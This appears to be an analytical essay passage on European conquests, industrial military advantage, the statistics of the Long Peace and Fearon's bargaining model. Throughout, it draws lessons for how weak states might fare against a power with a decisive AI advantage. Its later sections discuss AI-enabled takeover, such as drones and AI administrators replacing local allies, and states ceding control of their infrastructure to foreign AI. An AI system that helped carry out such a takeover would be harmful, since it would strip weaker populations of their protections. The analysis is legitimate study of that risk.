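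The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military advantage over Asian and African states until the Industrial Revolution. His article *Myths of military revolution* points out that the innovations said to have made European armies superior, such as new tactics and stronger states, were absent from European expeditions overseas. He attributes the Europeans' early expansion to local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful states. In much of Asia, Europeans had to ask permission to open a trading post.

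The Portuguese record partly supports each argument. Portuguese ships had a clear advantage at sea because they were strong enough to carry heavy guns and fire them in broadsides. On land the Portuguese advantage faded quickly. The Chinese captured Portuguese guns, copied them, and used them to defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. In 1546 an official complained that local kingdoms around Cochin had more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannons. A year later the sultan of Gujarat tried to draw a Portuguese force away from its boats, and its commander turned back when he noticed. Both sides knew that the Portuguese were much weaker inland. De Jesus concludes that Portuguese superiority had largely disappeared by the middle of the century.

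But he also describes a case that doesn't fit Sharman's argument, in which European methods worked abroad. Albuquerque had adopted drilled formations of pikemen and gunners on the advice of veterans of wars in Italy, and near Goa in 1512 he used them to force an enemy with plenty of guns to retreat.

The dates of European conquest help show how much industry mattered. Europeans dominated about 35% of the globe at the start of the nineteenth century and over 80% by its end, according to LibreTexts' *Technology*. The Industrial Revolution can't explain the first 35%, because it had hardly begun even in Britain in 1800, as Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* notes. Much of that land was in the Americas, where disease had killed most of the inhabitants. But more than half of the final total was added during the nineteenth century, so Daudin (2016) overstates the case in his review of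 Hoffman's book when he writes that the conquest largely happened before the Industrial Revolution.

### Steamships, quinine and rapid-fire guns

Historians have long argued about why Europeans wanted colonies. In a 1979 article summarised in *Imperialism and War Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick asked instead how they were able to take so much land so quickly. He emphasised steamships, medicine and better guns.

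Before steam, European power in Africa mostly stopped at the coast. Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* explains that sailing ships were too awkward to go far up rivers. Malaria was a greater obstacle. When Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger in 1832, 39 of the 48 Europeans with him died. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamer up the same river, gave his crew quinine every day, and brought all the Europeans back alive. Disease, which had helped Europeans conquer the Americas, had kept them out of West Africa's interior until they found a way to prevent it.

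Guns changed most in the second half of the nineteenth century, when breech-loading rifles and then machine guns replaced muskets. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army of about 26,000 fought some 50,000 Sudanese. It killed about 11,000 of them in a morning and lost 48 men. No sixteenth-century weapon gave an army such an advantage in open battle. Even with these weapons, the British relied on Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, who made up about two thirds of their army.

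China's defeat in the First Opium War (1839–42) shows how an industrial power could force concessions from a country of about 400 million people without occupying it. In 1842 a British fleet, with steamers towing the sailing ships, carried about 10,000 soldiers up the Yangtze and captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that brought grain to Beijing. The emperor's government then agreed to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain had little wish to govern China but wanted access to trade, which it could get by threatening the grain supply the Chinese government depended on.

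### Japan, Siam and Ethiopia

Hoffman lists only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as places that had escaped European rule by 1914. Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia had also escaped it.

Japan was the only one of these states to catch up with the industrial powers in war. In 1853 an American squadron of four warships arrived to demand trade, and within five years Japan had signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and over foreigners on its soil. A new government took power in 1868. It abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription, hired foreign engineers, and sent students abroad. Japan took about 40 years to become a regional power, defeating China in 1895, and about 50 to beat a European one, Russia, in 1905. It was fairly lucky, because for much of the first two decades the Western powers were busy with wars elsewhere and more interested in China. Japan used its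 new strength against weaker neighbors, taking Taiwan in 1895 and annexing Korea in 1910.

Siam never came close to matching France or Britain. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to the land east of the Mekong. It ceded more territory to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909. King Chulalongkorn modernised the administration, which gave foreigners fewer excuses to intervene, but Siam probably survived mainly because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their forces out of Siam's central river basin, because each preferred a weak neighbour to a strong rival on its border.

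Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating Italy in battle. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles from French and Russian suppliers, and from the Italians while they still hoped to make him a client ruler. At Adwa in March 1896 he had roughly 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, against about 17,000 on the Italian side. The Italian columns lost touch with one another while marching through mountains at night with poor maps, and Menelik's army defeated them separately. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

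Both weapons and organisation mattered to Ethiopia. Menelik had persuaded regional rulers with armies of their own to fight together. Cortés had relied on local allies such as the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs, but Italy found few important allies of that kind in 1896.

### How industry widened the gap in incomes

Most people in weaker countries experienced the Industrial Revolution as a slow change in relative wealth. The table shows the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of how many times higher output per person was in Britain than in three Asian countries.

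| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| China | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 15 | 14 |
| India | 3.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 11 | 14 |

The early figures are rough. They also don't isolate the effect of technology, since Britain ruled India for most of this time and China went through several wars and revolutions.

Japan took about a century after 1868 to reach British incomes, and India and China had not begun to close the income gap between 1820 and 1950. But Japan defeated Russia in 1905, when people in Britain were still about three and a half times as rich as people in Japan. A government can put its best engineers and most of its foreign currency into an army and navy, while raising everyone's productivity requires change in every farm and workshop. A country trying to protect itself therefore doesn't have to catch up in everything.

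### Which lessons carry over to AI

The conquests show that an attacker can take over without starting out stronger than everybody else combined. They are weaker evidence about how likely a takeover is, because people remember successes like Cortés's better than the expeditions that failed.

Kokotajlo anticipates this objection. He predicted a third case like Cortés and Pizarro, looked for one, and found Albuquerque. He also argues that there were few failed attempts. But when someone asked him about failures after his talk, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

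Stronger powers also had larger failures. The Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses, drove the Spaniards out of seven towns after 1598, and stayed independent until the 1880s. In January 1842, a few months before Britain's victory on the Yangtze, about 16,000 British and Indian soldiers and civilians retreated from Kabul, and Afghan forces killed or captured nearly all of them.

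Quick and easy conquest looks much less common when these cases are included. The long-run outcome looks no better, since most of the world still ended up under European rule. An attacker that can survive many failures doesn't need good odds on any single attempt. Spain could send another expedition after losing 300 men in Florida, whereas the Aztecs had to win every time.

For the conquests to count as evidence about AI, some of their conditions have to hold again:

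- The weaker side must be divided, with factions that expect to gain by helping the newcomer.
- The newcomer must understand its opponents better than they understand it.
- The weaker side must be unable to strike back at the newcomer's home.

The first condition plainly holds today, both between countries and within them. The second is doubtful between states, which have studied each other for a long time, though it could hold if a company or government kept its best models secret. The third doesn't hold for states with nuclear weapons, because they can threaten a stronger country's homeland, whereas the Aztecs couldn't threaten Madrid and the Chinese couldn't threaten London.

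Cortés, Clive and the British in Sudan all depended on local soldiers, which gave those soldiers and their leaders some leverage. Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies, for example, kept special privileges under Spanish rule, although the Spaniards broke other promises to them. The AI case is worse in this respect, because a conqueror with enough drones and AI administrators would have much less need to offer anyone such terms.

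The survivors had advantages that a fast transition might remove, the most important of which was time. Between 1820 and 1870, British output per person grew by about 1.3% a year while India's hardly changed, so the ratio of British to Indian output per person nearly doubled. If output per person grew by 30% a year in one country and 3% in another, the ratio would rise by as much in under three years. Japan's new government needed five years after taking power just to introduce conscription.

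Rival suppliers helped Ethiopia and could help weaker states again, as long as the United States and China both have something to offer and each fears the other's influence. But Menelik could keep using his rifles after the Italians became his enemies, while a country that uses a foreign company's AI over the internet can lose access in an afternoon. A closer precedent for that kind of dependence is the Sultanate of Bijapur in the 1540s. De Jesus describes how it relied on Portuguese shipments of horses and sulphur for its wars with neighbouring kingdoms. The Portuguese governor used this trade to press Bijapur for peace. Models with open weights are more like the rifles, because the developer can't take back a downloaded copy.

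Rough terrain is probably the least reliable protection, because mountains slow soldiers but do little against drones and nothing against hacking. Ethiopia's mountains did not stop Italy when it invaded again in 1935, this time with hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas. Ethiopia had almost no planes or anti-aircraft guns. Italian troops entered the capital after seven months and stayed for five years.

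## How historians and statisticians judge a stable period

The great powers have not fought one another on the scale of the world wars since 1945. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the Long Peace. If the world has changed permanently, weaker states have less to fear from a new gap in technology than the peoples Europe conquered did, but if the great powers have just been lucky, earlier history is a better guide to the risk weaker states face.

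Whether a period counts as stable depends on what has to stay the same, for whom, and over which years. Peace between great powers, fixed borders, lasting governments and few war deaths per person don't always occur together. North Korea has had the same ruling family since 1948 and nearly the same border since 1953, but famine killed hundreds of thousands of its people in the 1990s.

### Peace for some and war for others

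After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to settle their disputes at congresses, and France joined them in 1818. Under this arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, no two of the five went to war until 1854. In 1858 the historian Henry Thomas Buckle called the nearly forty years of peace unparalleled, and wondered how much of the improvement came from better moral feelings. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, call his account the first theory of a long peace. They concede that Buckle was more or less right for another five decades, before the most murderous century in history.

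Buckle's peace did not reach very far. While it lasted, Britain defeated the Marathas in India and then defeated China, France invaded Algeria, and Russia fought to subdue the peoples of the Caucasus. Smaller European nations often did badly too. The settlement of 1815 gave Venice to Austria and Genoa to the king of Sardinia, and left most of Poland under Russian rule. In 1823 a French army marched into Spain to restore its king's absolute power. The five governments had good reason to call this order stable, but it offered little to Poles who wanted their own state.

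How stable a period looks also depends on the years chosen. A historian who stops in 1853 finds unbroken peace between the great powers, but continuing to 1871 adds the Crimean War, France's war with Austria in 1859, and Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

The Cold War was also peaceful mainly for the great powers and their closest allies. Borders in Europe barely moved between 1949 and 1989, and American and Soviet armies never fought each other there. But the Soviet army invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep obedient governments in power, and there was far more killing in Asia and Africa. *After the Hemoclysm* gives a range of 544,000 to 718,000 battle deaths for the Korean War alone. The paper cites the historian Paul Chamberlin, who argues that the superpowers pushed the violence of their rivalry onto poor countries. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel,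 who wrote the paper, agree, but they think the European powers did this even more in the nineteenth century.

Gaddis wrote about devastating limited wars and a great deal of civil violence, and was surprised only that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, reports that the sociologist Michael Mann considers the theory ad hoc because it covers only Western Europe and North America.

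The Long Peace is evidence about how often great powers attack each other, but a small state needs to know how often they attack small states. Koreans, Vietnamese and Afghans all suffered such attacks during the same period.

### What a constant yearly risk would produce

Suppose the risk of a war on the scale of the world wars is the same every year. Two such wars began in the 123 years from 1823 to 1945, so a simple estimate of the risk is 2/123, or about 1.6% a year. The probability of 81 quiet years, from 1946 to 2026, is then

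$\left(1 - \frac{2}{123}\right)^{81} \approx 0.27$

A run of luck this long would not be very surprising, but the result is quite different if we count all wars between great powers, which are more common. Great powers fought each other in the Crimean War, in 1859, 1866 and 1870, in Russia's 1904 war with Japan, and in the two world wars. That makes seven wars in 123 years, or roughly one every 18 years. If the average gap is 20 years, the yearly risk is 5% and the chance of 81 years without such a war is under 2%.

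| How often such a war came | Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Quiet years needed before the chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice in 123 years | 1.6% | 27% | 183 |
| Every 40 years | 2.5% | 13% | 119 |
| Every 20 years | 5% | 1.6% | 59 |
| Every 10 years | 10% | 0.02% | 29 |

The peace looks unusual if any war between great powers counts, and fairly ordinary if only world wars count. The first result also depends on whether China was already a great power when American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. If it was, the quiet period starts in 1953, and the chance of 73 quiet years is still only about 2.4%.

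These percentages make the peace look more surprising than it is, because people chose 1945 as the starting point after seeing what came before and after it. *Forecasting* compares the Long Peace to a target that a Texan paints around the bullet holes after shooting at a barn. If the risk is a constant 5% a year, the chance of a quiet run of at least 81 years somewhere between 1823 and 2026 is about 11%.

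### Why a few wars cause most of the deaths

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, found that the sizes of wars follow a simple rule. Above some minimum size, the probability that a war kills $x$ people is

$\Pr(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}, \quad x \geq x_{\min}$

This is a power law, in which a lower $\alpha$ means that very large wars are less rare. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested it on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with $\alpha$ at about 1.53.

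The share of those wars that kill at least $x$ people is $(x/x_{\min})^{-(\alpha-1)}$. About 30% of the wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths in these data, more than 2,000 times the minimum, but by this formula about one war in 60 would be at least as deadly.

Human height does not follow a power law. If it did, and Americans' average height stayed the same, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, according to Clauset. Someone walking along a line of them would pass many tiny people before meeting a giant who changed the average height of those passed so far.

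A list of wars has the same problem. Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. These killed about 1.07 million people each on average, but half killed no more than 40,000. The Second World War, at 73 million deaths including civilians, accounts for about an eighth of the total. An average over a few quiet decades will usually be too low because it is likely to miss the rare wars that kill the most people. When $\alpha$ is below 2, as Clauset's estimate is, the formula has no finite average.

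### The case that nothing has changed

For their technical paper, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used conflicts from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State, each with more than 3,000 deaths. A direct fit also gave them an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed each death toll $Y$:

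$\varphi(Y) = L - H\log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$

$L$ is the smallest toll that counts and $H$ is the world's population. The formula hardly changes the toll of an ordinary war, but it stretches tolls close to $H$ towards infinity. This let them use standard methods for extreme events, which assume no upper limit, and then convert the results back. Their estimate of the true average was at least 1.5 times the average in the record, because two thousand years is too short to contain a representative number of the worst wars.

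Over the last 500 years, for which records are better, they found no trend in how often large wars began. Wars that killed at least 20 million people came 252 years apart on average, or 73 years apart if each death toll is scaled up to today's population. They conclude that a few decades without such a war are evidence neither for nor against a lasting change.

Old death tolls are often little better than guesses. To allow for this, Cirillo and Taleb replaced each toll with a random number between the lowest and highest estimates, and repeated this 100,000 times. Their results about very large wars held up, and would hold even if a third of the conflicts were missing. But Spagat and colleagues set this work aside because Cirillo and Taleb have not published their data and did not test for a change at any particular date. A test over 500 years could easily miss a change in the last 70.

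Clauset used public data to test whether the process that produces wars changed after the Second World War. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of wars by deaths. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated many alternative histories in which the process never changes. In each, he kept the starting year of every real war and gave it a size drawn at random from the whole record.

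About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the Long Peace. About 11% had one as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. Clauset also estimated a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one such war every 161 years.

At the earlier rate, we would expect about ten large wars between 1940 and 2003, and a simple calculation gives only a 5% chance of five or fewer. Clauset's figure of 62% is much higher mainly because he counted a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history. He also drew war sizes from the whole record, including the quiet years. His method guards against choosing which period to test after seeing the data. The simple calculation makes more sense for someone who had a good reason to expect a change in the 1940s, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, before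 looking at the data.

Clauset also estimated how much longer the peace would have to last before it counted as a trend by the usual 5% standard. If large wars continue to come every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003. If there had been no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

According to Spagat and colleagues, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He fitted one power law to wars from 1816 to the end of the Second World War and another to later wars. If large wars had become rarer relative to small ones, the second curve should have fallen more steeply. He could not reject the hypothesis that both curves had the same slope, and took this as a sign of continuity.

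### Which wars the standard list leaves out

Clauset and Braumoeller both used the Correlates of War project's list of interstate wars. The list includes only wars that involve sustained battles between the armed forces of at least two states and cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, according to *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*. For the nineteenth century, the project counted a government as a state only if Britain or France recognised it.

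This rule removes many wars against weaker peoples from the list. Spagat and colleagues point out that the list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and that China seems to be at peace until 1884. Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War is missing, and so is Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa. The nineteenth century looks calm partly because the list leaves out much of colonial conquest.

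Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a newer list compiled by the political scientist Jason Lyall. It has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that each caused at least 500 battlefield deaths, and the fighters don't have to belong to recognised states. In Project Mars, wars began nearly twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, whereas on the older list they began about half as often.

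The main test compares the number of wars between 1951 and 2011 with the number expected if the rate up to 1950, about 1.34 wars a year, had continued. At that rate there would have been about 82 wars. There were 49, and the chance of so few is less than one in ten thousand. For wars with more deaths than the median of 4,178, about 40 would be expected at the earlier rate. There were 28, and the chance of that few is about 3%.

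The evidence is much weaker for the largest wars. Project Mars lists three wars with more than 100,000 battlefield deaths in the nineteenth century (one every 33 years), seven between 1900 and 1950 (one every seven years), and four since then (one every 15 years). By this measure, the period since 1950 looks peaceful only compared with the half-century before it.

Better medicine may explain part of the decline. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that doctors now save many soldiers who would once have died, so the same amount of fighting causes fewer deaths. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is a real part of the decline, and that counting only battle deaths hides how bad earlier wars were. Project Mars records about 100,000 battlefield deaths for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, while estimates of all deaths are in the tens of millions.

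### Deaths or deaths per head

The evidence for a decline gets stronger when researchers divide war deaths by world population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, about 5% of everyone alive. The Second World War killed more than five times as many, but about 3% of the world's population. Estimates for An Lushan range from 8 million to 36 million, so this ranking is uncertain.

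Spagat and Van Weezel had earlier used a different list of wars to look for a change in 1945 or 1950. They found good evidence that wars became smaller from 1950, but only when measured by deaths per head of population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), Van Weezel likewise found a decline only after adjusting for population. He estimated a probability of 66% or more that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947.

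Clauset objects that dividing battle deaths by world population makes almost any period of population growth look more peaceful. He writes that this amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would raise the level of violence in a war in Yemen. His objection matters when studying whether the causes of war have changed, but deaths per head is the right measure of how likely a random person is to die in battle.

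Neither measure is much use to a small state judging its own danger. Paraguay may have lost more than half its people in its war against Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870, but that loss was well under a thousandth of the world's population at the time.

### Looking for the date of a change

Choosing 1945 or 1950 in advance could make researchers miss a change at some other date. Change-point methods search the whole record instead. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, put wars in order of their starting dates and looked for the best places to cut the list. They chose the number of cuts $m$ and their positions $\tau$ to minimise

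$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C_i + f(m)$

$C_i$ measures how badly a single pattern of war sizes fits the wars in segment $i$, and $f(m)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of cuts. Without the penalty, the method could always improve the fit by cutting the list into smaller pieces.

Researchers first tested the method on simulated wars where nothing had changed. One version of the penalty still found a change in about 44% of trials, and another found at least three changes in about 64%. The researchers therefore had most confidence in dates that both versions picked. Agreement between the two versions makes false alarms less common, but a single date from such a search is still weak evidence.

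In the Correlates of War data, which for this study included civil and colonial wars, both versions found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second. A second list, by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, showed a clear change in deaths per head around 1994 and weaker signs of a change in the 1830s. Fagan and colleagues think the first pair of dates supports the idea of a Long Peace mainly by showing how violent the period from 1910 to 1950 was. The years after 1950 may have been a return to normal after an exceptionally bad half-century.

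Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used their own change-point method, also designed for data with a few huge wars, and estimated that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift towards less deadly wars. They used the same list of interstate wars as Clauset, so better data can't explain why they found a change and he didn't. But Hjort had estimated 1965 in an earlier, simpler analysis of that list, which suggests that the exact year depends a good deal on the method.

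### Why finding no change does not show that nothing changed

Clauset and Braumoeller failed to reject the hypothesis of no change. That would be strong evidence of continuity only if their tests would probably have detected a change, and with so few large wars, they might well have missed one. Spagat and colleagues checked this for their own method and found that it had less than an even chance of detecting a real 30% fall in the rate of wars above the median size.

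The constant-risk example shows the same limit. Going 81 years without a world war would be certain if such wars had become impossible in 1945, and would have a probability of 27% if the risk had not changed. Even the most hopeful hypothesis therefore makes this record less than four times as likely as no change does. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put about 79% on the hopeful one. If the risk had only halved, the probability of 81 years without a world war would be about 52%, so the record is only weak evidence for a halving over no change at all.

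The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Clauset accepts that there may have been a change and claims only that it can't have been dramatic, while Spagat and colleagues admit that their evidence is weak for the largest wars. Conventional wars of all sizes taken together have very probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody can yet tell from the record of past wars whether the risk of another world war has fallen.

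### Near misses and missing witnesses

A list of wars leaves out near misses, so a year of narrow escapes looks like any other quiet year. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

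Suppose there have been ten crises since 1945, each with a 5% chance of nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten without one is about 60%, so we would probably have the clean record we have now. We can therefore learn from near misses about risks that don't show up in a count of wars. Near misses are hard to count, though, because governments hide them and historians disagree about how close each one came to war.

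Survivorship bias is a further problem, because we can study only the histories that someone survived to study. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented them from having the discussion. If 100 planets like ours each had a 1% yearly risk of a war that nobody survives, about 44 would still have historians after 81 years. Those historians would all find that no such war had ever happened on their planet, just as historians on a perfectly safe planet would.

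This bias is complete only for wars that would kill everyone. A nuclear war in 1960 would probably have left historians alive in New Zealand or Argentina, and they would have recorded it. Most wars that threaten weaker states would also leave many witnesses, so a period without such wars is ordinary evidence about how likely they are.

### Conflicts today

Cirillo and Taleb's list of wars ends in 2015, and the lists in the other main studies end between 2003 and 2011. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project, keeps a more recent count. It includes any armed conflict over government or territory that involves at least one state and causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It counted 61 such conflicts in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Eleven of them caused at least 1,000 deaths each.

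Counting deaths gives a different picture from counting conflicts. There were about 129,000 battle deaths in 2024, well over half of them in Ukraine. That is about 1.6 for every 100,000 people worldwide, compared with roughly 120 in an average year of the Second World War. A count of conflicts also treats a border clash with 30 deaths the same as the war in Ukraine, and it tends to rise as the number of states grows. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

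The year 2024 was the worst since 1946 by one measure but far from the worst by another. Nearly all of its 61 conflicts were internal, usually between a government and rebels. People in those countries often have more to fear from their own government or its armed opponents than from a foreign army.

Spagat and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the war in Ukraine was almost certainly already in the top quarter of conventional wars since 1800. They did not think one war could reverse the decline, and cautiously predicted that the next few decades would resemble 1951 to 2011 more than the 150 years before. But they allowed that a big change in the world could reverse it, or might already have done so.

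### When the causes of peace change

Every forecast in this debate assumes that the causes of war and peace will stay roughly the same. Buckle assumed this too, 56 years before the First World War. Cirillo and Taleb compare him to the economist Ben Bernanke, who in 2004, three years before a financial crisis, explained why economies had become so stable.

Clauset finds his own result mysterious because the record of interstate wars since 1823 fits a single unchanging process, despite enormous changes in population, trade, technology, the number of states and the way armies fight. If he is right, new technology may affect the overall risk of war less than people expect. He also suggests another explanation, which is worse for weaker states. War may have become less common in Europe and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the world total stayed the same.

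Spagat and colleagues think the rate fell around 1950 for identifiable historical reasons. Both sides learned from the Korean War that trying to overturn the other's position by force was very dangerous, and leaders learned to keep their wars limited. Peacekeeping and the end of colonial rule helped later. If they are right, the risk of war can change within a few years when its causes change, and it can presumably rise as quickly as it fell. Clauset names several ways it could rise, including alliances collapsing, trade ties weakening and democracies becoming autocracies. According to V-Dem's figures, that shift toward autocracy is already under way.

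If AI made war more likely, it would take a very long time to tell from the historical record. Suppose the transition raised the yearly risk of a war on the scale of the world wars from 1.6% to 5% for ten years. The chance of such a war during that decade would rise from about 15% to about 40%. But there would still be a 60% chance of no such war, and people looking back could easily conclude that the transition had been safe.

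## Why strong parties often leave weak ones alone

Even in violent periods, most strong states leave most of their weaker neighbours alone. Luxembourg has an army of about 1,000 and France could occupy it within days, but hardly anyone in either country expects that to happen. Strong parties hold back for at least six reasons, and AI would affect each reason differently.

### Six reasons for restraint

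Conquerors often lose more than they gain. American forces took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in 2003, then stayed for more than eight years and lost about 4,500 soldiers, most of them after the city had fallen. An occupier needs people to guard roads, run offices and find rebels. AI could do much of this work with cameras, drones and automated administration, which would make occupation cheaper. A conqueror with its own AI workers would also lose less if the inhabitants fled or refused to work, because it would mainly want their land, minerals and power stations. But a state whose economy is growing very fast has better uses for its resources than a war. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that a confrontation with China could divert resources from rapid growth in the United States and deprive it of the gains from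 trade.

Weaker parties are also useful as partners, but by Emerson's rule, this protects them only until the stronger party finds a substitute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects AI chips to matter more and population to matter less for national power, because a large number of AI agents could replace a skilled workforce. Countries that mainly supply labour would lose leverage. Countries that supply chips, electricity or copper could gain leverage while the leaders in AI are still building data centres.

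Some weak parties can hurt a stronger one badly without being able to defeat it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do it. Smaller weapons can work in a similar way. Ukraine had almost no navy in 2022, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. AI could help weak states by making such weapons cheaper and more accurate, but it could also help a strong state find and destroy the weapons first. Nuclear weapons will probably continue to protect the states that have them, if Fearon is right about first strikes.

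Third parties sometimes defend weak states against strong ones. Iraq conquered Kuwait in two days in August 1990 and lost it about seven months later to a coalition led by the United States. The territorial integrity norm, the rule that states may not take territory by force, helped outsiders agree that they should act, but they also needed enough power to reverse the conquest. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could reverse its conquests. If the United States and China stay roughly equal in power, each will have reasons to keep the other from taking over smaller countries.

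A strong state may also worry about its reputation. If it crushes one neighbour, the rest may arm themselves or turn to a rival, as the Melians warned the Athenians. But the Athenians wanted a reputation for harshness, so concern for reputation can also favour an attack. It restrains a state only if that state will need other states' trust later, and a state with a decisive advantage might not need it.

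Finally, some people with power don't want to harm those without it. After 1807 Britain spent decades using its navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, from which it had profited. AI could make generosity much cheaper relative to a rich country's income. Output in the 58 low-income countries is equal to about 31% of American output today, but would be only about 3% if the American economy grew tenfold while theirs stayed the same. But human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse cruel orders, and AI systems that replaced them might obey.

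Moral concern is the only one of these reasons that doesn't depend on what the strong party stands to gain or lose. A decisive advantage could weaken all the other reasons at once, and nobody knows how to predict whether a party with that advantage would be kind.

### How much a weak party can keep without a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. A war ends with some division of land, money or influence. If the two sides had agreed on that division beforehand, both would have avoided the losses from fighting.

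In his model, A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$. The war costs A an amount $c_A$ and B an amount $c_B$. These costs are relative to the stakes, so they count as large if there is little to win. A can expect $p - c_A$ from fighting, and B can expect $1 - p - c_B$. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share, $x$, satisfies

$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$

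Suppose two parties are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war for the whole amount, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

In this model, the weaker side doesn't necessarily get a fair share. The table shows how much B can keep without a war as A's strength and costs change.

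| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Share B can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0–0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0–0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0–0.55 |

When A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.95, both sides still prefer many possible bargains to fighting, but B now gets a share of at most 0.15 and perhaps nothing. The weaker side can therefore lose almost everything without a war, and a count of wars would not show that loss.

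B can keep at most $1 - p + c_A$, which rises with the damage A would suffer in a war. In the last row, B would almost certainly lose a war but might still keep more than half, because winning would hurt A so much. North Korea is in roughly this position. If AI let the stronger side fight with little damage to itself, as in the third row, B would lose most of the little it could otherwise have kept.

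Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims at almost no cost. In Fearon's terms, the strong state's probability of winning, $p$, is close to 1 in both cases, but its cost of fighting, $c_A$, is close to zero only in the overwhelming case. A weak state that faces an advantage that is decisive but not overwhelming can therefore still hope to keep something.

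A weak state can also lose its share in small steps. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a later result of Fearon's about states bargaining over territory that provides military strength. Each piece one side gives up makes the next demand harder to resist. If small concessions shift power only a little, the two sides never fight, and one side keeps making demands that leave the other just indifferent between fighting and giving in. Siam lost territory to France and Britain in a somewhat similar way. A country could give up control of its software in the same way, first letting a foreign company's AI run the tax office, then the power grid, and eventually the air defences.

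If some bargain is always better for both sides than war, wars need another explanation. One is that each side has secrets and reasons to lie about them. If both sides in the $100 example are certain of winning, each will insist on at least $80, and no split can satisfy them. Something like this happened before Japan's war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed a Japanese boast, and revealing the war plan would have made it useless.

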